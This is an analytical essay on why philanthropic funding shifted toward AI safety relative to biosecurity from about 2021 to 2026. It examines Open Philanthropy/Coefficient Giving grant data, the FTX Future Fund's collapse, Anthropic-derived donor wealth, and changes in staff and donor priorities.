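Open Philanthropy's spending on technical research did not follow the number of groups doing it. Spending fell while 39 new groups appeared, then rose from $46 million to $157 million in 2025, when the list gained only five more. The funder's AI grants overall did grow in line with the number of groups from 2021 to 2024, with both rising about 2.6 times, as one would expect if the supply of grantees determined spending. But they match partly because the 2024 total includes fieldbuilding that the 2021 figure mostly leaves out.

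The list includes university laboratories, teams inside AI companies and a government institute, many of which never needed philanthropic funding. It also dates Google DeepMind's safety work from the company's founding in 2010, which exaggerates the field's early size.

The same analyst estimated that about 400 people worked on AI safety, in technical or other roles, in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of about 40% a year. Some of that growth is due to a longer list of organisations, and researchers who commented thought the figures left out many academics and Chinese institutes.

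### The 50% estimate

In March 2024 the funder gave a slightly higher estimate, of around 50% annual growth in catastrophic-risk projects above its bar. Berger thought this was because more people were working on these risks. If the growth stopped, he expected to have to lower the bar or move money to other causes, but he had not decided which.

Spending on AI and biosecurity has grown much faster than the 50% a year at which Berger thought the supply of good projects was growing. Open Philanthropy committed $198 million to these areas in 2024. At 50% annual growth, this would have reached $297 million in 2025 and $446 million in 2026. The actual total was $416 million for 2025 and will be more than $1,150 million for 2026.

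A backlog could explain most of the gap. Suppose spending matched the available projects in 2022 and then stood still for two years, while the stock of good projects kept growing by 50% a year. By 2026 the stock would be worth about $1 billion:

$198M × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = $1,002M

That is close to what the funder is spending. But the explanation works only if good projects went unfunded in 2023 and 2024, which would mean that a shortage of projects didn't hold spending down in those years.

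### Why technical spending was too slow

Berger's reasons for calling the 2024 rate of technical spending too slow, given in the previous section, fit this reading. He cited a failed senior hire, disappointment with earlier grants and slow updating, which all concern the funder, and did not say that too few researchers applied.

Berger reports that Peter Favaloro took over Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety portfolio in late 2024, after the organisation failed to find an outsider with long experience in the field to lead it. Information security work, such as protecting model weights from theft, had no clear owner there for several years, even though staff had seen early on that it mattered.

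A year earlier Berger had explained that such people were scarce because other funders had neglected catastrophic risks for so long that there was no large professional community to hire from. The shortages of grantmakers and researchers therefore had the same cause, and training programmes could help with both. But Berger also wrote that the organisation itself had hired too slowly for this work and so could not take up all the opportunities that came with the new interest in AI.

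Of the reasons, disappointment with earlier grants comes closest to a shortage of grantees. If past research had produced little, a careful funder would cut back and wait. Berger later decided this had been the wrong lesson.

### The 2025 call for proposals

Early in 2025 the technical team concluded that funding and talent had replaced a lack of useful research directions as the main limits. The team acted on this with Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which listed 21 research areas and set aside roughly $40 million to spend over five months, or substantially more if the applications were good enough.

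Researchers needed to send only 300 words to apply, and the team aimed to reply within two weeks. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing time to a new research organisation. The team described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand for funding, and encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant.

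Technical grants numbered more than 200 in 2025 and averaged less than $800,000 each. Berger attributes that year's rise in spending partly to the call and a simpler approval process for its grants. Other grants contributed too. If the call had spent only its planned $40 million, it would account for about a third of the increase.

Applications closed in mid-April, and the money went out within the year. That is too little time for hundreds of people to retrain or for dozens of organisations to form. Most of the capacity paid for in 2025 must already have existed in 2024, when the funder spent less than a third as much. Part of the rise could reflect a change among grantees, because better AI models let existing researchers run more experiments and spend more on computing. This is one reason the number of organisations is a poor guide to how much money a field can use.

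Another funder found plenty of applicants in the same period. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The project's backers had put up £27 million by then. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several governments, but the announcement does not list Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. Many of the 740 or so rejected proposals may have been poor, but the project's spending was not limited by a shortage of applicants.

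### Larger grants and faster approvals in 2026

In 2026 Coefficient Giving also increased its spending by giving much larger sums to existing and newly founded organisations. Its grants to Resolution, Epoch AI and Redwood Research alone come to almost $300 million, close to 30% of the billion dollars it expects to commit to AI this year.

Epoch AI is an example of how much more funding an organisation can take on in a short time. Its *Funders*, which lists gifts of $70,000 or more, records $2.0 million from Coefficient Giving and its predecessor in 2022, $7.1 million in 2023, $4.1 million in 2024 and $8.6 million in 2025. In October 2026 Epoch received a single payment of $22.7 million, about a third of a new $68 million grant. It is roughly tripling its capacity to use the money.

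A funder can increase the amount of money its grantees are able to use. In a September 2026 Coefficient Giving post, Oehlsen explains that her staff encourage strong grantees to plan for larger budgets. Some of the extra money buys computing power, and some raises salaries so that grantees can compete for top talent. A laboratory that doubles its pay can spend far more without hiring any more researchers. The higher pay may be worthwhile, since AI companies offer the same people much more, but spending can therefore rise without any increase in the supply of grantees.

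Coefficient Giving also cut the work involved in each grant. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. Twelve days after the first conversation, the funder approved an initial $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Oehlsen still says that staff time is the main limit on the organisation's impact. Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI who now helps lead Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking, makes the point more strongly in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. With one fewer grantmaker, he writes, that money usually sits in an account for another year. His organisation routinely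 hires fewer people than it planned.

These are recruitment posts, so the people who wrote them had a reason to stress the shortage. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says other major funders report the same problem, but it discloses that Coefficient Giving is the organisation's main funder and the author's former employer.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted Muehlhauser's account. He named five organisations, including MATS and Apollo, that he thought could use an extra $10 million well, and asked why they still needed donors if money was going unspent. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which sometimes takes on people like him for a month or two to recommend grants. He argued that if this is easy and works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it is hard, the smaller fund may be doing harm.

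Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It wants a wider range of donors, and money from other donors is scarcer.
- It could use more money productively, but not well enough to clear Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It received a grant recently, and staff cannot check every few months whether it needs more.
- It is waiting in a queue for staff to review it.

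Only the last two questions are about staff time. The answer to the second could change if the funder's views or wealth changed, even if the organisation stayed the same.

Muehlhauser also said that much of the new staff time would go into deciding what the field lacks, recruiting founders and helping them start, rather than reading applications. His team closed a call for proposals to free up time for this. It was probably the call for AI governance work. Open Philanthropy had told applicants to that call that more than 20 other philanthropists might also fund them.

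The staff shortage is real, but it results partly from a choice to create new grantees. A funder could spend faster with the same staff by giving more to organisations it already knew. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Longview Philanthropy will direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026 with 13 staff, or $27 million each, while Coefficient Giving will direct about $1 billion with 70, or $14 million each. These figures are guesses, and Longview may benefit from research that Coefficient Giving's staff have already done. Berger defended the slower method in March 2026, writing that creating a new grantee takes far more work per dollar at first but, in his organisation's experience, can bring more capacity and impact later.

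### Biosecurity and nuclear risk

Supply can explain AI's rising share only if the number of fundable organisations grew faster in AI than in work on other risks. Berger's 50% estimate covers all catastrophic risks together, and the counts of groups and papers cover only AI, so neither allows that comparison.

Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI and biosecurity both slightly more than doubled. It would be a coincidence if the number of good organisations in two such different fields had doubled in the same year, so a cause inside the funder seems more likely. Oehlsen took charge of biosecurity in mid-2024 and of AI in March 2025, and Coefficient Giving has been trying to speed up its grantmaking in every area.

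Its biosecurity staff create organisations and agendas too. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the team, has a four-part plan: protective equipment, buildings that resist contamination, systems that detect any pathogen, and rapid medical treatments. The team also backed the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which worked with more than 30 scientists to warn about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that life uses.

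Earlier evidence supports the supply explanation better. In 2015 Open Philanthropy saw more projects ready for funding in biosecurity than in AI, and the two causes received similar amounts until 2022. Slow growth in the number of AI organisations could have kept AI's share down in those years, even if staff already thought AI was the larger danger.

Nuclear risk is an exception, since spending on it did not follow the number of organisations able to use the money. Open Philanthropy passed it over in 2014 because the field already had donors, so a good supply of organisations can count against a cause.

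### Who created the grantees?

Funders help create the organisations they later judge good enough to fund, so growth in supply can result from funders' earlier conviction. Coefficient Giving and its predecessor supplied about 96% of the roughly $50 million in gifts whose size Epoch AI discloses. Epoch also earns money from contracts, but its growth can hardly be an independent reason for Coefficient Giving to spend more, because Coefficient Giving paid for so much of it.

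Often the grantmaker supplies the idea too. 80,000 Hours reports that Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient Giving, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had considered one before, but his advice and the grant persuaded it to go ahead. In another case, two researchers leaving a major AI laboratory received seed money for a new organisation. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker, thought both would probably have accepted other offers if the decision had taken longer.

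The supply of grantees would have been an independent cause of the growth in spending if capable people had entered the field without the funder's help. The best evidence that many did comes from the conference papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the tally tracked. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Across all years, 120 of more than 2,000 papers mention Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements. The method misses some links, and a paper on making models harder to trick may have little to do with the catastrophes that longtermists worry about. Still, most of the growth in published research came from people outside the organisations that longtermist donors support.

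The evidence from other donors is mixed. The Bulletin estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 2025, while the other AI safety funders it lists gave about $150 million in total. Muehlhauser says he does not know many of the grantees in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round, which suggests that some organisations developed without the funder he works for knowing about them. But he also says that many of the round's grantees previously received grants from that funder.

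Good Ventures had unspent money, but Muehlhauser attributed this to a shortage of grantmakers. His team also wanted dozens of projects for which it had received no good applications, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies. Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, looks for people to fill such gaps, especially among staff at the leading AI companies. The organisations these people start will be in next year's counts, but they will exist because funding was already available.

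## Did changes in donors' wealth shift the share?

Changes in donors' wealth did shift AI's share, but by less than one might expect from the sums involved. They mostly moved money between global health and catastrophic risks as a whole, and had little effect on how funders divided the catastrophic-risk money between AI and biosecurity. The main exception is the collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022. The fund had given more to biosecurity than to AI, so losing it raised AI's share of the remaining money by roughly ten percentage points, although no surviving funder had changed its views.

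### The boom of 2021

When Moskovitz's fortune grew, global health gained first. Axios' *Philanthropy in the age of crypto* (2021) reported that Open Philanthropy would raise its support for GiveWell's charities from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021, and then to $500 million a year. The article attributed the increase largely to his soaring net worth, which included Facebook shares and a $7 billion stake in Asana, his second company. Open Philanthropy called the plan tentative and said it could revisit the plan if its available assets changed.

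Extra wealth did less for longtermist causes. Berger (2023) explained in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the size and number of good opportunities had limited longtermist spending more than money had. Unlike large health charities, the young AI field could not use another hundred million dollars almost at once. Through 2022, about 30% of Open Philanthropy's funding went to longtermist areas and 70% to global health and wellbeing, a portfolio that also covers farm animals.

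### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund began in February 2022 and planned to spend at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Forbes put Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion in mid-2022, according to *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*. *Future Fund*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a team of five, including William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, Karnofsky's former colleague at Open Philanthropy.

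By late June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, using three methods to choose them. Its staff picked some projects themselves. An open call ran for three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications. The fund also gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. The three methods produced very different splits. The biosecurity column includes some work on recovering from catastrophes, and the columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

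| Who chose the grants | Grants | Total | AI | Biosecurity | AI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's staff | 25 | $73M | $5M | $18M | 22% |
| Staff, from the open call | 69 | $27M | $5M | $12M | 29% |
| Regrantors and other recommenders | 168 | $31M | $11M | $1M | 92% |
| All | 262 | $132M | $20M | $30M | 40% |

On the same measure, AI's share of Open Philanthropy's funding was between 51% and 66% in early 2022. The Future Fund gave more than twice as much longtermist money as Open Philanthropy in those months, so its preferences strongly affected the overall share.

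The staff may have favoured biosecurity because it had larger projects to fund, rather than because they cared less about AI than the regrantors did. The staff's $18 million for biosecurity went to three projects, while the regrantors' $11 million for AI went to 60. In 2022 AI safety had many individuals who could use $100,000 or $200,000, but perhaps few organisations that could use $6 million. If so, a fund that wanted to spend quickly would have found it easier to spend on biosecurity, whatever it thought of the risks. The staff chose only one AI grant, which is too little evidence to tell whether this explanation is right.

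By September the FTX Foundation, the Future Fund's parent, had given away $160 million. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* gives a guess that 50% to 80% of it, or $80 million to $128 million, went to longtermist causes. Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees had also led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic, much more than the foundation ever gave away.

In November the exchange collapsed and the fund closed. Some grantees had hired and planned around grants that were never paid, and others faced demands to return money they had received. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it and funded some of them. It had never taken money from FTX, but it had planned on FTX continuing to give.

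### Open Philanthropy's review, step by step

Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell. In November it paused most new longtermist commitments. Staff then ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funds, by asking, for pairs of grants, which one they would keep if they could make only one. They also calculated how much they could spend each year if the capital had to last 20 to 50 years, assuming longtermist work would get 30% to 50% of it.

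As a result, Open Philanthropy raised its bar for funding. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the earlier spending would have met it, with a range of 40% to 70%. He still expected longtermist funding to stay level or rise, because so many good projects had lost their other funder. Open Philanthropy lifted the pause early in 2023.

At the end of 2022 the staff had also begun a larger review, to advise Tuna and Moskovitz on dividing money between global health and catastrophic risks. Berger argued that the fall in their assets should reduce global health funding more than catastrophic-risk funding. Most health grants promise about the same good per dollar, so they lie close to the funding bar, and a small rise in it rules many of them out. Catastrophic-risk grants vary more, and some are far enough above the bar to survive almost any increase.

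The grants to GiveWell's charities show the effect. Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, reported that the global health bar had risen from 1,100–1,200 in July 2022 to slightly over 2,000. A bar of 2,000 means that each dollar must do as much good as giving $2,000 to people who earn $50,000 a year, or roughly a year of healthy life for every $50.

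A funder that spends until its last dollar only just meets the bar should cut spending by an amount that depends on how quickly returns fall. Open Philanthropy gave GiveWell's recommendations $350 million in 2022. Taking 1,150 as the old bar:

Logarithmic returns: $350M × (1,150 ÷ 2,000) = $201M

Square-root returns, which fall more slowly: $350M × (1,150 ÷ 2,000)² = $116M

Open Philanthropy cut the figure to $100 million a year. This is close to the square-root result, which fits the funder's view that returns to GiveWell's charities fall more slowly than a logarithm implies. The match is partly a coincidence, because the calculation leaves out GiveWell's other donors. They were expected to give $421 million in 2024, up from about $117 million five years earlier, and could pay for the best programmes without Open Philanthropy.

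Berger's argument is harder to check for catastrophic risks. About 45% of past longtermist spending fell below the new bar for that area, so the higher bar affected those grants too. But the two portfolios use different scales, so outsiders can't tell whether their bars rose by comparable amounts.

Before the Future Fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy expected it to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, a forecast that Berger calls very wrong in hindsight. The collapse cut the money that Open Philanthropy expected for catastrophic risks by more than half. Under logarithmic returns, halving a field's money doubles the value of the next dollar. For example, if the field had expected $250 million a year from the Future Fund and $200 million from everyone else, losing the Future Fund would cut the total from $450 million to $200 million and make the next dollar 2.25 times as valuable.

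How much money a funder should move in response to another donor's pledge depends on what the funder already does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has $600 million and gives equal weight to health and catastrophic risks. Another donor pledges $300 million for catastrophic risks, and no one else gives to either cause.

| Situation | Funder's health grants | Funder's catastrophic-risk grants | Catastrophic risks' share of its budget |
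|---|---|---|---|
| The other donor gives $300M | $450M | $150M | 25% |
| The other donor disappears | $300M | $300M | 50% |
| It disappears and the funder's budget falls by a quarter | $225M | $225M | 50% |

In the first row, health and catastrophic risk each receive $450 million, including the other donor's money. When that donor stops giving, the funder doubles its catastrophic-risk grants to keep the two totals equal, even though its beliefs about the risks have not changed. The last row shows that a smaller budget does not change the split if returns are logarithmic in both causes. So Berger's first argument holds only if returns fall more slowly in health than in catastrophic risk.

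Open Philanthropy kept its higher bar for catastrophic risks and aimed to roughly double its spending on them over a few years, if it could find good enough grants. It committed $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations over three years. It planned to maintain or increase its other health and animal welfare programmes, and to review the whole division again before the end of 2026.

By then its assets had partly recovered. In October 2023, when Berger and Oehlsen wrote, the assets were about a third below their level at the end of 2021, and by March 2024 they were about a quarter below it. The decision to shift money towards catastrophic risks did not show in the grants until 2025, when the share of the funder's giving that went to these risks rose.

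The episode also changed which projects looked worth funding. Open Philanthropy had helped buy Wytham Abbey, a conference and retreat venue near Oxford, when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful. After FTX collapsed, the purchase no longer met Open Philanthropy's bar for funding, and it asked the charity that owned the building to sell. Berger did not consider the lower return a mistake in itself, because he thought a funder that would regret none of its grants after losing half its expected money had been spending too cautiously.

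### AI and biosecurity after the collapse

The fall in assets gave no reason to prefer AI to biosecurity, and the loss of the Future Fund gave a reason to prefer biosecurity. In the first part of 2022, the two funders granted $35–48 million for AI and $44 million for biosecurity. Without the Future Fund, AI would have received $15–28 million and biosecurity $14 million. If returns are logarithmic, losing the Future Fund made the next dollar about three times as valuable for biosecurity (44 ÷ 14) and about twice as valuable for AI.

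A funder filling the gap left by FTX should therefore have leaned towards biosecurity. In all of 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $168 million to AI and $30 million to biosecurity, less than the two funders had given biosecurity in about half of 2022. The loss of FTX's money cannot explain that choice, but a belief that AI had become more important, or a larger supply of good AI projects, could.

The loss of the Future Fund explains part of the rise in AI's share across all funders. AI received 44–52% of the two funders' combined funding, or 51–66% with the Future Fund excluded, a difference of 7 to 14 points. By 2024, AI's share was 85%. About a quarter of the rise therefore came from losing a donor who gave more to biosecurity. This assumes that the Future Fund would have kept its early split, but the fund was four months old and could easily have changed it.

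Open Philanthropy's AI grants rose from $64 million in 2021 to $168 million in 2024, and they rose even allowing for the broader definition in the later figure. If the fall in its wealth had squeezed out biosecurity because AI grantees had first call on a shrinking budget, AI spending would have stayed level while biosecurity spending fell.

### Money from the AI boom

Anthropic's staff and founders may soon give away far more than Bankman-Fried ever did. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates three sources of money:

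- Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion at the price on November 23. It has not said when the fund will start paying out.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, and the company adds up to three shares for each one pledged. At $95 a share the match would be worth about $53 billion.
- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

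The founders' pledge has grown quickly on paper. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which implies a total of about $21 billion for the seven pledges. In March, *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published by Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, put the total at $37.8 billion. The founders pledged the same 80% of their wealth throughout, so the increase came only from the company's higher price.

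Hardly any of this money can have reached grantees yet, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until late 2027 for most of theirs. But the expectation of new donors is one reason Coefficient Giving is already scaling up all its causes, since organisations need time to hire and plan. Its $1 billion commitment to GiveWell, announced in July, was based on the same expectation. This reason for spending faster does not favour AI over other causes.

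If returns to funding are logarithmic, donors have reason to give sooner. If a field's funding will triple next year, a dollar given then will do a third as much good as a dollar given now. But Open Philanthropy had also planned around a fortune it expected to arrive, Bankman-Fried's. Anthropic at least sells a real product, and courts are unlikely to reclaim gifts of shares that employees earned legitimately. The share price could still fall, and a grantee that had tripled its staff in anticipation would then have to shrink. Coefficient Giving admits that it does not know how much money will come or when.

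How new wealth changes AI's share depends on which causes the donors prefer, even if nobody learns anything new about the risks. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about $1 billion to AI in 2026 and perhaps $200 million to biosecurity. An extra $1 billion a year from new donors for the two causes would be less than 1% of the value of Anthropic's fund, the employees' pledges and the match.

| How new donors divide $1 billion | AI | Biosecurity | AI's share |
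|---|---|---|---|
| No new money | $1,000M | $200M | 83% |
| All to AI | $2,000M | $200M | 91% |
| As the Future Fund did, 40% to AI | $1,400M | $800M | 64% |
| All to biosecurity | $1,000M | $1,200M | 45% |

People who work at an AI company that presents itself as focused on safety will probably favour AI when they donate. Transformer expects much of their money to go to safety research and to groups that test models. But some groups will refuse it. METR, which measures what AI models can do, takes no donations from AI companies or their executives, because it needs to judge them impartially. These donors therefore have fewer places to give within AI safety than Coefficient Giving has.

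Many donors may also skip longtermist causes. Transformer points out that donors who rely on GiveWell will fund bed nets and malaria medicine, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes charities that work on extreme poverty and wild animals and hope to receive some of the money. Anthropic's own early commitments include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to place early-career workers in non-profits, and $50 million for non-profits around San Francisco. If an analyst counted the $200 million as AI funding, AI's share would rise even though none of that money would go to catastrophic risks.

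Wealth from AI companies will also make the share harder to interpret. A breakthrough can raise Anthropic's value and shorten timelines in the same week, so the people who already cared most about AI would have more to give just as the evidence for giving to AI improved. Spending would then appear to follow forecasts, even if no donor had read one. Donors' wealth can also fall when AI has not become any safer. Between November 19 and 23, a lower share price cut the estimated value of the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the match from $156 billion to $144 billion. The loss was about twelve times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

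## How much depended on the views of a few staff and donors?

A few people could have made AI's share almost any size, because Coefficient Giving advised on most of the money and deliberately left its decisions to individuals. In 2025 Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave about $448 million to AI and biosecurity, 85% of it to AI. AI would have received 53% of the total if only Coefficient Giving had split its money equally between the two causes, and 82% if only the Survival and Flourishing Fund had.

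AI's share of funding did not simply depend on who was in charge. It was higher in 2024 under Berger, who had doubted the cause, than in early 2022, when he still shared the top job with Karnofsky, who had brought AI into the portfolio. Staff changes explain the timing of some AI grants better than they explain why AI overtook biosecurity. The donors' preferences affected which AI work they funded more than how much they spent on it.

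### Why Open Philanthropy wanted so few deciders

In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to "put major weight on the views of individual leaders and program officers". Program officers find and recommend grants in one field. The reason was a theory it called hits-based giving. Karnofsky suspected that the best philanthropy worked like venture capital, where investors expect most investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, so he saw no reason to prefer the safe one. He was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when it was highly controversial.

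Karnofsky thought that large groups rarely pick such projects, because a decision that many people with different outlooks can accept is usually easy to defend but unlikely to be extraordinary. He therefore wanted as few people as possible to set strategy. Formally, he and Tuna both had to approve every grant, but in the long run they hoped to defer to whichever staff member knew a field best.

Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, described a "50/40/10" rule for how far to defer. Applied to a program officer with $100 million to give, it would work like this:

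- Karnofsky and Tuna should understand, and be excited about, at least $50 million of the grants.
- For another $40 million, they should be able to see how someone who knew more might be excited.
- For the last $10 million, they would trust the officer even if they saw no case at all, provided the possible harm was manageable.

He acknowledged that delegation depends entirely on picking the right people, which he considered very hard, and that the more a leader defers, the easier it becomes for staff to favour people they know. His ideal recruit would make the decisions he and Tuna would make if they had more time and expertise. Hiring such people makes delegation safer for the leaders, but it also makes agreement between leaders and staff weak evidence that either is right, because the leaders chose the staff partly for thinking like them.

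Hits-based giving also makes the organisation hard to judge from outside. Karnofsky expected outsiders to see many of its grants as speculation from a self-reinforcing bubble, and he accepted a real risk that they would be right. He named one warning sign, that Open Philanthropy could find no experienced person in a field who agreed with its view of that field. By 2016 Stuart Russell and others shared its concern about AI, but this is weak reassurance, because a single such person is enough to avoid the warning sign. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, adds that staff forecast each grant's odds of success and check the forecasts later.

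### Who approved the grants

In the earliest days, according to Berger, getting a grant approved meant emailing Tuna. By 2016, both Tuna and Karnofsky had to approve it. In 2026, under Coefficient Giving's faster procedure, a grant usually needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and experienced staff can approve some discretionary grants themselves. One of these discretionary grants went from proposal to approval in three days.

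So the number of people who must agree on a grant fell from three, counting the investigator, to two. But far more people can now fill those roles, since the staff had grown to nearly 150 by the end of 2024. Individual grants therefore depend less on the chief executive than they did in 2016, but the division of money between causes still depends on the people at the top, several of whom changed in quick succession.

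| When | Change |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Berger becomes co-chief executive with Karnofsky |
| July 2023 | Berger becomes sole chief executive; Karnofsky turns to AI risk full-time and leaves in April 2024 |
| By March 2024 | Howie Lempel returns after seven years away and runs catastrophic risks as interim head |
| Mid-2024 | Emily Oehlsen takes over supervision of biosecurity |
| Late 2024 | Peter Favaloro takes over technical AI safety from Ajeya Cotra |
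| March 2025 | Oehlsen takes over supervision of AI as well |
| 2025 | Claire Zabel starts a team to plan for transformative AI within a few years |

AI's share of Open Philanthropy's AI and biosecurity money rose from 51–66% in early 2022 to 85% in 2024. If the split followed the chief executive's convictions, replacing Karnofsky with Berger should have held that share down. Several leaders were only interim for part of 2024, and by March 2025 only Berger and Oehlsen remained from the leadership team of a year earlier.

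The senior grantmakers, a level below, may have held the real power, but they were a very stable group, so constant views among them cannot alone explain why the funding split changed when it did. Until January 2024, three of the four most senior leaders on catastrophic risks had been there for at least eight years, and the fourth for five. Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser still help to lead the work. The same people were there in early 2022, when funding for AI and biosecurity was much closer to equal. Either their views shifted, or the evidence, the supply of grantees or the loss of FTX's money let them act on views they already held.

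### Technical safety under a new manager

The best test of whether funding depended on who ran a program is technical safety research, which Cotra ran until 2024. After Favaloro took over, its grants rose from $46 million to $157 million in a single year. But Coefficient Giving was increasing its grantmaking everywhere, and growth in the other budgets gives an idea of how much technical safety might have grown without the change in leadership.

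Biosecurity grants grew by a factor of 2.2 in 2025, and AI grants outside technical safety grew by a factor of 1.6. At those rates, technical safety grants would have reached about $100 million or $73 million, respectively. They were actually $57 million or $84 million higher, which is between half and three quarters of their $111 million increase. So most of the increase probably had a cause specific to technical safety.

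Favaloro's arrival is one possible explanation for the growth. Another is that better models had made safety experiments more productive, as Berger believed. These explanations are hard to separate because Favaloro took over the portfolio just as Berger was concluding that his organisation had been too slow. The failed search for a senior outsider before Favaloro's appointment suggests that Open Philanthropy's leaders already wanted to do more, so the growth may have depended more on filling the post than on anything distinctive in his views.

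Still, models had also improved a great deal in 2023, when Open Philanthropy's technical grants fell. At least one other funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for technical work on its own judgement before Open Philanthropy expanded. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says the organisation was glad of this. Both funders could see the same models and many of the same researchers, but the Fund moved first. This is good evidence that the people in charge mattered, but at Open Philanthropy their effect was to delay AI spending. The delay was not due to a lack of conviction about AI in general, since Cotra, who ran these grants, had come to expect AI much sooner than before.

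### What Tuna and Moskovitz wanted

Open Philanthropy recommended grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid for them. For years this division made little practical difference. But in March 2024 Berger wrote that he was working more closely with Moskovitz and Tuna than before, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's input. He welcomed the change and expected them to keep deferring to staff to an appropriate degree.

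Three months later, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new causes in the near term. It said the cuts came to less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff. Its leaders were stretched thin by too many strategies and wanted to concentrate on the ones they believed in more strongly.

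Neither organisation published a full list. In *An update from Good Ventures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Berger gave research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration as one example of work his staff had hoped to explore. In October 2025 he reported that Good Ventures was again open to it, and to considering more proposals on right-of-centre AI policy and on "macrostrategy", the study of humanity's long-run prospects. Good Ventures also cut funding for work on wild animals and invertebrates. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the think tank Rethink Priorities reported that the change had ended support for much of its work on animals and, more speculatively, estimated that it had also cost it significant funding for research on digital sentience.

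Moskovitz wrote in the comments that every cause took up his attention and political capital and caused him stress, on top of the money. He said he had deferred to staff for a long time, until it became too much. He could not follow every grantee, and he had disagreed with the results too often to trust by default. "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either," he added.

His main opponent was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. Habryka thought the policy amounted to a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions, including anything linked to the rationality community, the people around LessWrong who study how to reason well. He argued that Lightcone plainly worked on AI safety, yet Open Philanthropy could no longer fund it. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises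 a later podcast interview in which Habryka said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that this had tightly constrained Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description. Habryka had lost funding, so he was hardly neutral, but Moskovitz conceded that he had needed broad rules because he could not judge each grantee separately.

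The dispute over the cuts matters less for AI's share than its intensity suggests. Suppose the cuts removed as much as a tenth of what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given to AI in 2024. Without them, it would have given $187 million instead of $168 million, and AI's share of AI and biosecurity funding would have been 86% instead of 85%. The cuts affected the defunded fields much more, because a field like digital minds had few other donors and could lose most of its prospects for funding in one decision.

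The cuts also show Moskovitz's own priorities. He told Habryka that AI safety deserved more of the couple's attention in this period, and that he felt "more than fully occupied" with it. This counts against the view that the money went to AI because the donors belonged to a tight community and absorbed its beliefs. Moskovitz put AI first in 2024 even though he was publicly falling out with part of that community and did not trust his advisers' judgement in general.

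By March 2025 the grants were also a less reliable guide to the staff's opinions, because donors other than Good Ventures were providing more money and each wanted to spend it on particular causes. Berger concluded that the split between causes had never perfectly reflected his leadership's "unconstrained recommendations" and now reflected them less than before.

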